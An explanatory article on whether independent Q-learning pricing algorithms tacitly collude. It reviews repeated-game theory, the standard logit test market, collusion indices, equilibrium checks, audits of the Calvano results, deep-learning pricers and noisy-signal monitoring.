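# Do Independent Q-Learners That Cannot See Their Rivals' Prices Learn to Collude?

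## What counts as collusion, and what can a pricing algorithm observe?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set and revise the price of a product. Some pricing programs follow rules that a person wrote. Others learn by trying prices, recording the profit from each, and moving towards those that earned more. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion*, cite an estimate that by 2015 algorithms helped to set the prices of roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. When two competitors both use learning programs, each program's profit depends on what the other does. In simulations, such pairs often settle on prices above the competitive level without communicating.

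Collusion can be explicit, with an agreement between firms, or tacit, without one, and researchers disagree about what else tacit collusion requires. Bichler and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive benchmark that learning algorithms reach without being instructed to. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), uses a narrower definition from the antitrust scholar Joseph Harrington, in which collusion requires a scheme of reward and punishment that gives each firm a reason to keep its price high. On their view, a high price could also come from a failure to optimise. The narrower definition is more useful because it leaves "supracompetitive price" as a neutral term for any price above the competitive level, whatever the cause.

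### A game with two prices

A small example shows what such a scheme involves. Two firms sell similar products, and in each period both choose a high or a low price at the same moment. A firm's own profit depends on the pair of choices:

| | Rival prices high | Rival prices low |
|---|---|---|
| Firm prices high | 10 | 0 |
| Firm prices low | 14 | 4 |

Suppose the firms set prices only once. If its rival prices high, a firm earns 14 by pricing low and 10 by pricing high. If its rival prices low, it earns 4 by pricing low and nothing by pricing high. A low price is better in both cases, so both firms price low and earn 4 each, although each would earn 10 if both priced high. Low-low is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither firm gains by changing its own choice alone.

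Repetition changes the calculation, because a firm can now answer today's price tomorrow. How much tomorrow matters depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present worth of one unit of profit earned a period later. A profit of 10 in every period for ever is then worth 10/(1 − δ) today. Let both firms follow the rule "price high until anyone prices low, then price low for ever", which game theorists call a grim trigger. A firm that keeps to the rule earns 10 per period. A firm that undercuts earns 14 once and 4 in every period after that. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

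10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 4δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 14 − 10δ, so δ must be at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 4) = 0.4. The threat is also credible, because once either firm has priced low, each expects the other to price low from then on, and a low price is the best response to a low price. With a discount factor of 0.4 or more, the pair of grim triggers is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that neither firm can gain by switching alone to any other strategy, even after a deviation.

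Two firms that price high whatever happens would produce the same record of prices as two firms playing a grim trigger, so an observer who sees only prices cannot distinguish them. Pricing high unconditionally is not an equilibrium at any discount factor, because either firm could take 14 in every period without provoking a response. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) calls this pattern "naive collusion" and proves that it cannot be an equilibrium unless the price is an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

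Debates about pricing algorithms often run together the claims that prices are high, that the firms' strategies hold them up, and that play is an equilibrium. In the two-price game they come apart:

| Rule that both firms follow | Discount factor | Price charged | Does a price cut provoke a response? | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always high | any | high | no | no |
| Grim trigger | 0.3 | high | yes | no |
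| Grim trigger | 0.95 | high | yes | yes |
| Always low | any | low | no | yes |

In the row for 0.3, punishment follows every cut, yet cutting is still more profitable, worth about 15.7 against 14.3 for keeping to the rule. Evidence that a firm's algorithm retaliates therefore doesn't establish that undercutting is unprofitable. In markets with more than two prices, retaliation can also make a one-period cut unprofitable while a longer, better planned deviation remains profitable. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) bases its study of learned pricing rules on this possibility. But if prices stay above every one-shot equilibrium and play is an equilibrium, some response to undercutting must be keeping them there.

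Even proof that two algorithms had reached a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game would tell us very little about what customers pay. The folk theorem, a family of results on repeated games, states that if players are patient enough, almost any pattern of average payoffs can arise in an equilibrium, provided it is feasible and gives each player more than that player could secure against the most hostile opponents. In the two-price game, a firm can always secure 4 by pricing low. Patient firms can therefore sustain 10 each by pricing high, or an average of about 7 each by taking turns to undercut, and they can also stay at 4. Chica and colleagues note that earlier theorists showed that strategies that look back only one period can support any such payoffs among sufficiently patient players. The grim trigger needs only one period of memory, since it prices high if both prices were high last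 time and low otherwise.

### The standard test market

Most simulations use a market with more prices and smoother demand, which Calvano and colleagues made the standard one. Two firms each sell one product at a marginal cost of 1, and buyers may also buy neither. Demand follows the logit formula. With prices p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1 ]

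and earns (p₁ − 1) · q₁. The 2 is the quality of the product, the lone 1 in the denominator stands for buying nothing, and 0.25 measures how different the two products are in buyers' eyes. A smaller number would make them closer substitutes. Because the products differ somewhat, a firm that charges slightly more than its rival keeps part of its custom, and the competitive price lies above cost even without any collusion.

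The one-shot Nash price, at which neither firm gains by changing its own price when they play once, is about 1.473. The monopoly price, which maximises joint profit, is about 1.925. Each firm earns a profit of about 0.223 when both charge the Nash price and 0.337 when both charge the monopoly price. Against a rival that charges 1.925, the best single-period reply is to cut to about 1.66, which earns roughly 0.412. These three profits correspond to 4, 10 and 14 in the small game, and the same calculation gives a threshold of (0.412 − 0.337)/(0.412 − 0.223), or about 0.4. Calvano and colleagues report the same threshold for grim-trigger strategies. Their simulations use a discount factor of 0.95, well above this threshold, so collusive equilibria exist for firms that can respond to each other's prices.

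To compare outcomes, researchers place the average price on a scale between the two benchmarks. The collusion index in the form that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use is

(average price − 1.473) / (1.925 − 1.473),

which is 0 at the one-shot Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, gives a worked case: sellers whose average price was 1.6461 had covered 38.3 percent of the distance.

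Other studies, including Calvano and colleagues and *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026), calculate the index from profits instead of prices. Both versions equal 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price, but they differ in between. Two firms that both held a price of 1.6461 would score 0.38 on prices and about 0.57 on profits, because joint profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and levels off near the monopoly price. A profit index of 0.6 in one study and a price index of 0.4 in another can therefore describe the same market at the same prices.

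Small positive values of the profit index also call for caution, because the algorithms choose from a grid, typically 15 evenly spaced prices from about 1.43 to 1.97, and the exact Nash price falls between two of them. Calvano and colleagues point out that firms charging the grid price just above the Nash price would already have a profit index of about 0.12. In any case, the index measures only how high prices are and can't identify the cause.

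### How Q-learning works

The algorithm in most of these simulations is Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989 for a single decision-maker in an unknown environment. The learner keeps a table of estimates called Q-values. Each entry Q(s, a) estimates the long-run payoff of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For a pricing algorithm the action is a price. The state is whatever information the algorithm conditions its next price on, for instance the prices both firms charged in the last period. After charging price a in state s, the learner observes its profit π and the new state s′, and revises one entry of the table:

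new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, a) + α · [ π + δ · max Q(s′, a′) ].

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the latest experience, which is the term in square brackets. That term is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the new state. The learner takes the new state's value to be its highest current Q-value in that state, over all prices a′. All other entries stay the same.

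An example from the two-price game shows how slowly this can work. A learner with no state holds only two estimates, one for each price. Suppose α = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, and the rival always prices high. The learner's estimate for the high price starts at 20, the exact value of earning 10 per period forever, and its estimate for the low price starts at 12. The learner tries the low price once and earns 14, which raises that estimate to 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × (14 + 0.5 × 20) = 13.2. This is still below 20, and it takes eleven such trials in total for the low-price estimate to overtake the high-price one.

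Those trials come from exploration, the deliberate choice of an action other than the one that currently looks best. In the usual scheme, ε-greedy exploration, the learner picks a price at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy action, the price with the highest Q-value in the current state. Calvano and colleagues set ε to e^(−βt), where t counts periods and β controls how fast exploration declines. In their main example β is 0.000004, so the learner picks at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods and about 2 percent after a million. Their table has 225 states and 15 prices, hence 3,375 entries, and random exploration alone visits each entry about 20 times on average. If exploration stops before the eleventh trial in the small example, the learner keeps pricing high forever, even though a low price would have earned more.

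### Why the convergence proof does not carry over

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that a single Q-learner converges to the best possible policy under certain conditions. One condition is that the learner keeps trying every action in every state forever. Another is that the environment is stationary, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same distribution of profits and next states.

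A rival that learns breaks the stationarity condition. In the two-price game, the high price earns 10 while the rival prices high and nothing while the rival prices low, so the value the learner is estimating changes whenever the rival's behaviour changes. A learner that cares only about current profit can be misled, even though the low price always earns 4 more than the high price against the same rival price. This happens if it formed its estimate for the high price while the rival was pricing high, and its estimate for the low price while the rival was pricing low. The estimates are then near 10 and 4, so the learner wrongly ranks the high price above the low one.

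Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, calls this a moving-target problem and notes that the guarantee does hold against a rival with a fixed strategy. Both learners may eventually settle, but this does not restore the guarantee when exploration fades exponentially, because each learner then makes only a finite number of random trials, about 250,000 on average with the schedule above. By the time the rival has stopped changing, the learner has almost stopped testing, so its estimates for rarely used prices still reflect the rival's earlier strategies.

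Independent Q-learners may still converge, possibly to an equilibrium, but the single-agent theorem does not guarantee either outcome. Some multi-agent algorithms, such as Nash Q-learning, replace the maximum in the update with an equilibrium payoff of the game. An independent learner treats its rival as part of the environment and leaves the update unchanged.

Researchers who work with independent learners therefore check the outcome after learning has finished. Calvano and colleagues count a pair as having converged once neither learner's greedy price has changed in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods. This criterion identifies a rest point, which the process will not leave without new exploration but which need not be an equilibrium. Researchers then usually switch off learning and exploration and study the two frozen policies. They measure the average price to see whether it is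 high. They also force one firm to cut its price for a period and record the other firm's subsequent prices to see whether its learned rule responds. To test for equilibrium, they compute the most profitable policy against the rival's frozen policy, which makes the environment stationary again, and compare it with the policy the firm actually learned. Calvano and colleagues test for a Nash equilibrium by checking only the states the pair actually visits, and for a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is much more demanding, by checking all 225 states.

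### What the algorithm observes

Every independent learner receives its own profit, which it needs for its update. Learners differ in what their state includes, which determines the strategies they can represent. Four information conditions cover most of the literature.

In the baseline of Calvano and colleagues, the state contains both firms' prices from the previous period. They consider this realistic for many online marketplaces because Amazon's interfaces let a seller look up the current and past prices of any product. A Q-table with these states can represent a grim-trigger strategy. Conjeaud and colleagues vary how recent the price information is, comparing learners that see the rival's current price with learners that see only the rival's average price since their own last update.

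With a **noisy market signal**, the firm observes only a market outcome that depends partly on chance, not its rival's price. *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2021) adapts this setting from a 1984 model by Edward Green and Robert Porter. A bad signal may mean that the rival has cheated or that demand was weak, so a firm that punishes its rival after bad signals will sometimes do so when the rival has not cheated.

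*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2021) studies learners that can condition on the price they charged last period but not on their competitor's. These learners have some memory, but a rival's price cut does not change their state.

**Some pricing algorithms observe only their own firm's profit.** A stateless learner holds one estimate per price, so its table has 15 entries on the standard grid. Bichler and colleagues call this kind of information bandit feedback and think it best describes real pricing agents, which often know little about demand or other sellers' strategies.

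An algorithm can receive information without conditioning its price on it. In the two-price game, a firm that prices high and earns nothing can infer that its rival priced low, and a program that stored last period's profit as its state could punish the price cut. A stateless learner receives the same zero profit but only uses it to update its running estimate of the high price's value.

If a firm's policy is frozen and ignores what its rival does, the rival's price today cannot affect the firm's price tomorrow, so the rival does best to choose whatever price earns the most in the current period. This is true of stateless policies and of policies that depend only on the firm's own past price. Two such policies can form an equilibrium only if they play a one-shot equilibrium in every period, however patient the firms are. The restriction is looser while a firm is still learning, because its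 rival's price cuts lower the Q-value of its high price and may eventually change which price has the highest Q-value. The Q-values then serve as a crude memory of the rival's behaviour, and this memory stops changing when the policy is frozen.

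## Do Q-learners that see each other's prices collude, and is the result an equilibrium?

When two Q-learners can base their prices on each other's last price, they nearly always settle well above the one-shot Nash price. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed in the standard market and ran 1,000 sessions for each. More than 99.9 percent of the sessions converged, typically after 400,000 to several million periods. The average profit index lay between 0.70 and 0.90 over the whole range of settings.

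The detailed results come from one combination of a learning rate, 0.15, and the slow exploration schedule described earlier. The average profit index was 0.85. Only 28 percent of sessions ended with both firms charging the same price in every period. In 37 percent the prices were constant but unequal, in 24 percent they alternated in a two-period cycle, and the rest had longer cycles.

In 50.5 percent of sessions, both algorithms passed a test for best responses in the states they visited. The share was 67 percent when prices were constant and only 2.5 percent when they followed long cycles. Algorithms that failed the test lost little, since the average loss over all sessions was 0.2 percent of discounted profit. Subgame perfect equilibria were very rare. Sessions that passed the test had almost the same profit index as the full set (0.854 against 0.849), so on this measure the high prices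 don't come from the learners' mistakes.

Adding firms lowered prices, though not to the competitive level. The profit index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Part of the fall may be because learners update each table entry less often. Each learner's table grows from 3,375 entries with two firms to about 50,000 with three and over 750,000 with four, while the exploration schedule stays the same. With more exploration and a lower learning rate, the index for three firms rose to about 0.75.

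### How the rival responds to a price cut

To find out why neither firm undercuts the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one firm to charge, for one period, the price that would maximize its profit in that period given its rival's price. The rival cut its price in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first firm's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by about 3 percent.

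The paper gives several reasons for reading this as punishment. After a small forced cut, both firms priced below the forced price in the next period. A system that mechanically drifts back to rest would not do this, the paper argues, but a firm that expects a price war would. Across parameter settings, the profit index was also higher where the rival's response was harsher, with a correlation of 0.76. Collusion also mostly disappeared where, in theory, it cannot be sustained. Learners with no memory of past prices came close to the competitive level, and so did learners with a discount factor of 0.35, whose profit index was 0.16. The index rose slightly again as the discount factor fell below 0.35, which fits less well. The paper attributes this rise to a side effect of the discount factor on the speed of learning.

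*Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023), by the same four economists, calls collusion spurious when prices stay high only because the learners have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's summary, the paper classifies the 2020 results as genuine because of the learners' response to forced price cuts and the results' dependence on the discount factor. Its example of spurious collusion is a learner with optimistic initial values, meaning Q-values so high that every price the learner tries does worse than its Q-value predicted. Calvano and colleagues had found in 2020 that such learners colluded almost perfectly with random exploration switched off.

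### Firms that take turns

The result also holds when sellers take turns setting prices. Klein studied two sellers of identical products who alternate, so each price stands for two periods. Each seller's state is the rival's current price. Costs are zero, total demand is one minus the lower price, and the seller with the lower price serves all of it. The sellers choose among seven prices from 0 to 1, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.95.

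Klein tests for equilibrium by comparing each learner's policy with the best possible policy against its rival's, holding the rival's policy fixed. After 500,000 periods, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached what he calls a collusive equilibrium, in which profits exceed a competitive benchmark and neither algorithm can improve on its policy. In 241 of these runs, the firms had reached the price that maximises joint profit, and each earned 0.125 per period, compared with about 0.061 in the benchmark. When Klein forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices kept falling for a few periods and then jumped back to the monopoly level, and the firm that had cut its price lost profit overall.

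With 25 prices instead of seven, profits stayed above the benchmark, but almost no run ended in equilibrium. The firms undercut each other step by step until one jumped back to a high price and the cycle restarted. Within each run, the same firm always made the jump. Its rival undercut it each time and earned more. The rival was playing a best response, but the firm that jumped could have done better by changing its policy.

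### Does a price war after a cut show punishment?

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reduced the standard market to two prices, the one-shot Nash price and the monopoly price. A learner that remembers last period's prices then has only 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs, few enough to check every one for equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.95 and with little exploration, three equilibria exist. In one, both firms always price low. In another, both play a grim trigger. In the third, both follow "win-stay, lose-shift", which means pricing high if the two firms charged the same price last period and low if they did not.

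They then ran 1,000 simulations with a learning rate of 0.15. About 41 percent ended in win-stay, lose-shift, 2.4 percent in grim triggers, 3.6 percent in permanent low prices and 53 percent in no equilibrium. Yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time, so at least two-fifths of the high-price periods came from runs outside the collusive equilibria. Slower exploration schedules raised the share of runs that ended in collusive equilibria to about 55 percent, and the fastest schedule cut it to 1 percent. The schedule matters because a collusive equilibrium cannot exist while the rival's prices are mostly random. In this game, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the firms explore in less than 29 percent of periods.

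den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of rules that produces the drop and return without being an equilibrium. Call the firms A and B:

| Last period | A's next price | B's next price |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | high | high |
| A low, B high | low | low |
| A high, B low | high | high |
| Both low | high | high |

If an experimenter forces A to cut its price, both firms price low in the next period and both price high in the one after. A loses from the cut if the discount factor is above about 0.27, so the episode looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But the third row shows that A never responds when B undercuts. B could charge the low price in every period and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338. Forcing B to cut would have revealed this for this pair, but the example shows that we can't tell from testing one deviation whether others are profitable.

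In 2022, Epivent and Lambin found a different problem in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Price rises set off the same price wars as price cuts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this in their 2026 audit, which trained 1,024 pairs of learners for two million periods each and then froze them. When they forced one firm up to the monopoly price, the rival cut its price in 960 pairs, on average from about 1.78 to 1.51. These cuts could still be punishment, since a grim trigger also reacts to any departure from the agreed price, and Epivent and Lambin note that such a rule can be part of an equilibrium. They add that nobody has documented a human cartel that punishes price rises.

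Calvano and colleagues averaged the learned rules across sessions and found an almost flat function with fairly competitive prices, which suggests a simpler account of these responses. Each pair has its own high-price state, and elsewhere its rules tend to prescribe low prices. Any departure from the high-price state, up or down, will then usually bring low prices in the next period. This would explain why both firms drop below the forced price after a small cut, and why the response hardly depends on the size of the cut. Among pairs that had settled at 1.82, the rival cut its price by 14 or 15 percent whether the experimenters had forced the other firm to 1.78 or to 1.43.

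The return to high prices is even weaker evidence. When two policies are frozen and have one period of memory, each pair of prices always leads to the same next pair, so prices must eventually settle or cycle from any start. In 89 percent of the audited pairs, all 225 states lead to the same final prices or cycle. Calvano and colleagues reported a similar figure, 92 percent, and took it to mean that the algorithms restart cooperation even after both have deviated. But if every state leads to the same prices, a return after a price cut provides no information about the cut. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on tables filled with random numbers, and prices returned to their starting values in 70 percent of trials. The trained pairs returned in 99 percent of trials and took about 5 periods, compared with 14 for the random tables, so training makes the return faster and more reliable.

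### Why two equilibrium checks can disagree

In the audit, the one-period undercut that Calvano and colleagues tested was unprofitable in 946 of the 1,024 pairs, or 92 percent. On average it gained 0.035 immediately and lost 0.208 in later periods. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then computed the best possible policy against each frozen rival, as Klein did. That policy raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 algorithms were already playing a best response, and both algorithms were doing so in only one pair.

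The two-price game from the previous section shows that both results can hold at once. Let the discount factor be 0.5. Suppose the firm's frozen rule is to always price high, and the rival's is to price low for one period after the firm undercuts it and high otherwise. If neither deviates, the firm earns 10 per period, which has a present value of 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20.

A one-step check asks what happens if the firm cuts its price once and then goes back to its own rule. It earns 14 in the first period. In the second it prices high while the rival prices low, so it earns nothing. From the third period on it earns 10 again. The total is

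14 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 20 = 19,

which is less than 20, so the rule passes.

A full best-response check also lets the firm change what it does afterwards. If it prices low in the second period too, it earns 4 during the rival's low-price period instead of nothing:

14 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 21.

Now the cut pays. Repeating this two-period plan for ever is worth even more, (14 + 2)/(1 − 0.25), or about 21.3.

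The cut looked unprofitable at first because the firm's own rule was a bad one in a situation it does not normally meet. By a standard result in dynamic programming, if a policy passes the one-step check in every state, no plan of any length can beat it. This guarantee does not hold if the policy passes only in the states the pair visits. A profitable plan that starts from the pair's usual prices rules out a Nash equilibrium, so the audit's finding does not depend on the stricter standard of subgame perfection.

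Calvano and colleagues say their test compares each firm's policy with the best response to the rival's frozen policy. But they compute the values by solving a system of linear equations, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read as a one-step check. This reading is plausible because the equations are linear only if the firm's later prices are fixed in advance. If it is right, 50.5 percent is the share of pairs in which neither firm can profit from a single deviation at the visited states, and far fewer pairs could be Nash equilibria.

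The differences between studies also follow the size of the learning problem:

| Study | Prices | Entries in each learner's table | Check | Runs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| den Boer and colleagues | 2 | 8 | full, in every state | about 47% |
| Klein | 7 | 49 | full | 67% |
| Klein | 25 | 625 | full | almost none |
| Calvano and colleagues | 15 | 3,375 | visited states, probably one-step | 50.5% |
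| Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | 15 | 3,375 | full | 0.1% |

Klein's result with seven prices shows that independent Q-learners can reach collusive equilibria and that a full check can confirm them. The same kind of check finds almost no such equilibria when the Q-tables are larger.

The 17.5 percent gain in the audit suggests how the best deviations work. At the average learned price of about 1.78, each firm earns roughly 0.32 per period, so the gain raises profit to nearly 0.38, above the monopoly profit of 0.337. On this grid, a firm can earn that much only while its rival charges more than it does. The best deviations must therefore steer the rival into states where it keeps its price high even though the other firm is undercutting it. Such states can easily persist because exploration has almost stopped by the time the pair settles, and the learners then have hardly any experience of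 states off their usual path.

In *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025) found the same weakness without computing a best response. They trained Q-learners in pairs, froze them, and set a learning rival against each one. The rivals used neural networks instead of a table. One was a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values and learns from random samples of its past experience. The other used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the pricing rule directly in small steps. The frozen Q-learners kept charging around 1.75 to 1.80. Both rivals settled near 1.60 and mostly earned a profit index above 1, while the Q-learners' index fell to around zero. The audit and this experiment both contradict Calvano and colleagues' conclusion that their algorithms, once trained, "cannot be exploited,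 no matter how smart the opponent is."

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their pairs for a fixed two million periods, with regular resets, instead of waiting until the policies had stabilised. To check whether this affected the result, they trained five more pairs under the original stopping rule. The one-period undercut was unprofitable in all five, but the best deviation still gained 10.4 percent on average. Five pairs is a small sample, and the lower gain suggests that longer training removes some of the mistakes.

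Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stay high because neither algorithm ever tries the profitable deviations. They compare the outcome to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player's beliefs are correct about everything it observes but may be wrong about what it never tests. On their reading, the collusion is genuine for a simple one-period price cut, which the rival's response deters, but spurious for the most profitable deviation. This is a fair summary of the evidence on both sides.

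### What happens when trained algorithms change partners

If each algorithm had learned its own collusive strategy, it should be able to use that strategy against another trained algorithm. Calvano and colleagues tested this by re-pairing algorithms from different sessions, with exploration off but learning still on. The profit index fell at once from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then rose as the new partners adapted, and settled somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

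If the algorithms keep learning during such a test, the result reflects both what they had already learned and what they learn from the new partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore froze the policies before re-pairing them. Over 2,000 random matches, the price index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, and in 7.4 percent of matches the average price was below the one-shot Nash price. The index was about the same, 0.138, when the matched algorithms had settled on the same price with their old partners. According to the audit, Eschenbaum and colleagues had already run this test on a grid of 20 prices. The re-paired policies returned on average to one-shot Nash play, which Eschenbaum and colleagues attributed to overfitting, meaning that each policy had adapted too closely to one training partner. Coordination survived better when the learners could condition only on their own last price.

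The audit also paired each frozen algorithm with a hand-written grim trigger, which started with a high price and would stop cooperating permanently if undercut. Within four periods, 77 percent of the algorithms had undercut it. A lack of memory cannot explain this, because hand-written punishment rules worked in a table of the same size.

These results limit what a firm could gain by training a pricing algorithm in a simulator and then deploying it against a rival it did not train with. If the algorithm stops learning once deployed, the collusion will mostly disappear. If it keeps learning, high prices can return, but this took tens of thousands of periods in the re-pairing experiment of Calvano and colleagues, and a real firm would earn less in the meantime.

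### Finer price grids

Real sellers can choose among far more than 15 prices. When the audit increased the number of prices within the same range, the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.33 with 50, 0.24 with 100 and 0.23 with 200. The audit attributes this to weaker coordination, because the same amount of exploration has to cover many more states.

The result with the finest grids probably reflects unfinished learning more than competition. A learner with 200 prices has 40,000 states and eight million table entries, and the audit trained it for only two million periods. The audit's price index of 0.24 corresponds to a price of about 1.58, which den Boer and colleagues calculate is also the best price against a rival that picks at random. In the standard set-up, a learner's initial Q-values already favour this price because they are calculated for a random rival. The audited pairs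 with 100 or 200 prices all ended very close to this price, as one would expect if most had hardly moved from that starting point. Calvano and colleagues also tried 100 prices, but ran sessions until behaviour was stable, and found a profit index of 0.70. The audit's price index converts to a profit index of only about 0.37. A finer grid makes coordination harder to learn, but the audit overstates the effect for learners with enough time.

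### Deep reinforcement learners

Tables become impractical in larger markets, so firms would more plausibly use neural networks, which apply what they learn about one price to similar prices. When Deng and colleagues paired identical algorithms that saw both firms' last prices, tabular Q-learners reached a profit index of about 0.6 in the standard market, while DQN pairs reached only about 0.1 and PPO pairs stayed near zero. The gap was smaller in a market for identical products, where Q-learners reached about 0.5 and DQN about 0.3. Deng and colleagues suggest that DQN colludes less because it learns from randomly drawn past experience, which breaks up the runs of similar periods in which two tabular learners can settle on a high price.

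Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reached a different result with another deep method, soft actor-critic. One neural network sets the price and a second estimates how good that choice is, while a reward for randomness keeps the algorithm exploring, particularly where its estimates are still uncertain. The algorithms chose from a continuous range of prices and maximised average profit, without discounting. Over 100 runs, prices fell towards the Nash level and then rose. After 50,000 periods the profit index averaged about 0.30, with single runs between 0.10 and 0.60. This is far faster than tabular Q-learning, but at one price change per hour, 50,000 periods would still take almost six years.

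The average alone is weak evidence of collusion, since Frick calculates that two firms picking prices at random from the permitted range would reach an index of 0.40. He therefore froze the policies and forced one firm to make its best single-period price cut. The cut was unprofitable in 36 percent of cases. His abstract describes this as a share of simulations, but in the paper's results it is a share of deviations by individual firms, with two per run. In the runs where the cut was unprofitable, the rival responded by cutting its own price sharply, and both firms then gradually returned to high prices.

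The 36 percent figure is hard to interpret without comparing it to earlier stages of training. After 10,000 periods, 41 percent of cuts were already unprofitable, but prices were still close to the Nash level, where a firm has little to gain by undercutting, whatever its rival does. The share fell to 29 percent after 30,000 periods, as prices rose, and then rose to 36 percent. When a cut was profitable, it typically raised average profit over the next 100 periods by only hundredths of a percent. Frick also repeated the cut for five consecutive periods, and 83 percent of the previously unprofitable deviations remained unprofitable. He did not compute a full best response, so nobody knows whether these pairs would do better on that test than the tabular learners in the audit.

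In a side experiment, Frick let PPO learners compete and found profit indices above 0.80 within about 5,000 periods. The learners priced high unconditionally and did not respond to undercutting. Deng and colleagues had found profit indices near zero for PPO in a market with the same demand and costs, so knowing which algorithm firms use is not enough to predict where prices will end up.

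## What if they see only a market signal or their own past price?

In the simulations described so far, each learner saw exactly what its rival had charged. Many firms see less. Some know only the market price, which also moves with demand, and others know only their own past choices.

### Price wars when nobody has cheated

Green and Porter showed in 1984 how firms can collude when they observe only a noisy market price. Each firm restricts its output as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below it, all firms return to competitive output for a fixed number of periods and then resume restricting it. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so the firms know that every price war follows a fall in demand. They still return to competitive output, because otherwise a firm could expand its output and blame the low price on weak demand.

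The two-price game shows what this costs. Suppose the firms see only whether the market was good or bad, and the profits in the table are now averages. The market is bad 10 percent of the time when both price high and 60 percent of the time when one undercuts. After a bad period, both price low for T periods. Let W be the value of colluding over and above pricing low for ever:

W = 6 / [1 − δ + 0.1 · δ · (1 − δ^T)].

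The 6 is the extra profit per period (10 minus 4), and the last term in the denominator reflects the cost of the wars. Undercutting gains 4 at once and raises the chance of a war by 0.5, so it does not pay if

0.5 · δ · (1 − δ^T) · W ≥ 4.

With a discount factor of 0.95, a one-period war is too short, since the left side is only 2.6. A two-period war is long enough, and the firms then earn a discounted average of about 9.1 per period. If a single bad period ended collusion for good, as under a grim trigger, they would earn only 6.1. With more noise, so that the market is bad 30 percent of the time without any cheating and still 60 percent with it, wars must last nine periods and average profit falls to 5.9.

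### Q-learners that see only the market price

In their 2021 study, Calvano and colleagues put two Q-learners in a market of this kind. The firms choose outputs instead of prices, costs are zero, and the price is

p = d − q₁ − q₂,

where demand d is 290 or 310 with equal probability. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium each firm produces 100 and earns 10,000 on average. Joint profit is highest when each produces 75, which earns them 11,250 each. The learners choose among 15 outputs from 70 to 105, and their state is last period's market price and nothing else. The learning rate, exploration schedule and discount factor are those of the 2020 study.

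A firm cannot always tell from the price whether its rival has raised output. If both firms produce 75, the price is 160 when demand is high and 140 when demand is low. But the price is also 140 when demand is high and one firm produces 95 instead of 75. About a third of the possible price levels are ambiguous in this way.

Over 1,000 sessions, the profit index averaged 0.76. If both firms held the same steady output, that would mean an average price of about 126, roughly halfway between the one-shot Nash price of 100 and the monopoly price of 150. Further runs varied demand and what the learners could see:

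| What each learner sees | Constant demand | Demand 290 or 310 | Demand 250 to 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Last market price only | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

With constant demand, learners that saw only the price did better than learners that saw both outputs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that their smaller table helped, because the same amount of exploration visits each of its 555 entries more often. A longer memory makes the table larger again, and learners that remembered three past prices reached only 0.65.

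The paper estimates that imperfect monitoring lowers the index by about 9 points with small demand shocks and 17 with large ones, after allowing for the effect of unsteady demand itself. The 17-point figure is not a clean comparison, because the runs with large shocks used a wider range of 27 outputs, while the constant-demand figures appear to come from the original 15. With the wider range and small shocks, learners that saw only the price reached about 0.80, so the larger shocks themselves lowered the index by about 8 points, and most of the collusive profit remained even with demand spread five times as widely.

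### How the price wars end

A learner that remembers only one period cannot follow Green and Porter's strategy, because it cannot count how many periods a price war has lasted. The price stays below the threshold that triggers a war while the war is going on, so the learner would continue it forever. The learned rules, averaged over all sessions, avoid this because output rises only gradually as last period's price falls.

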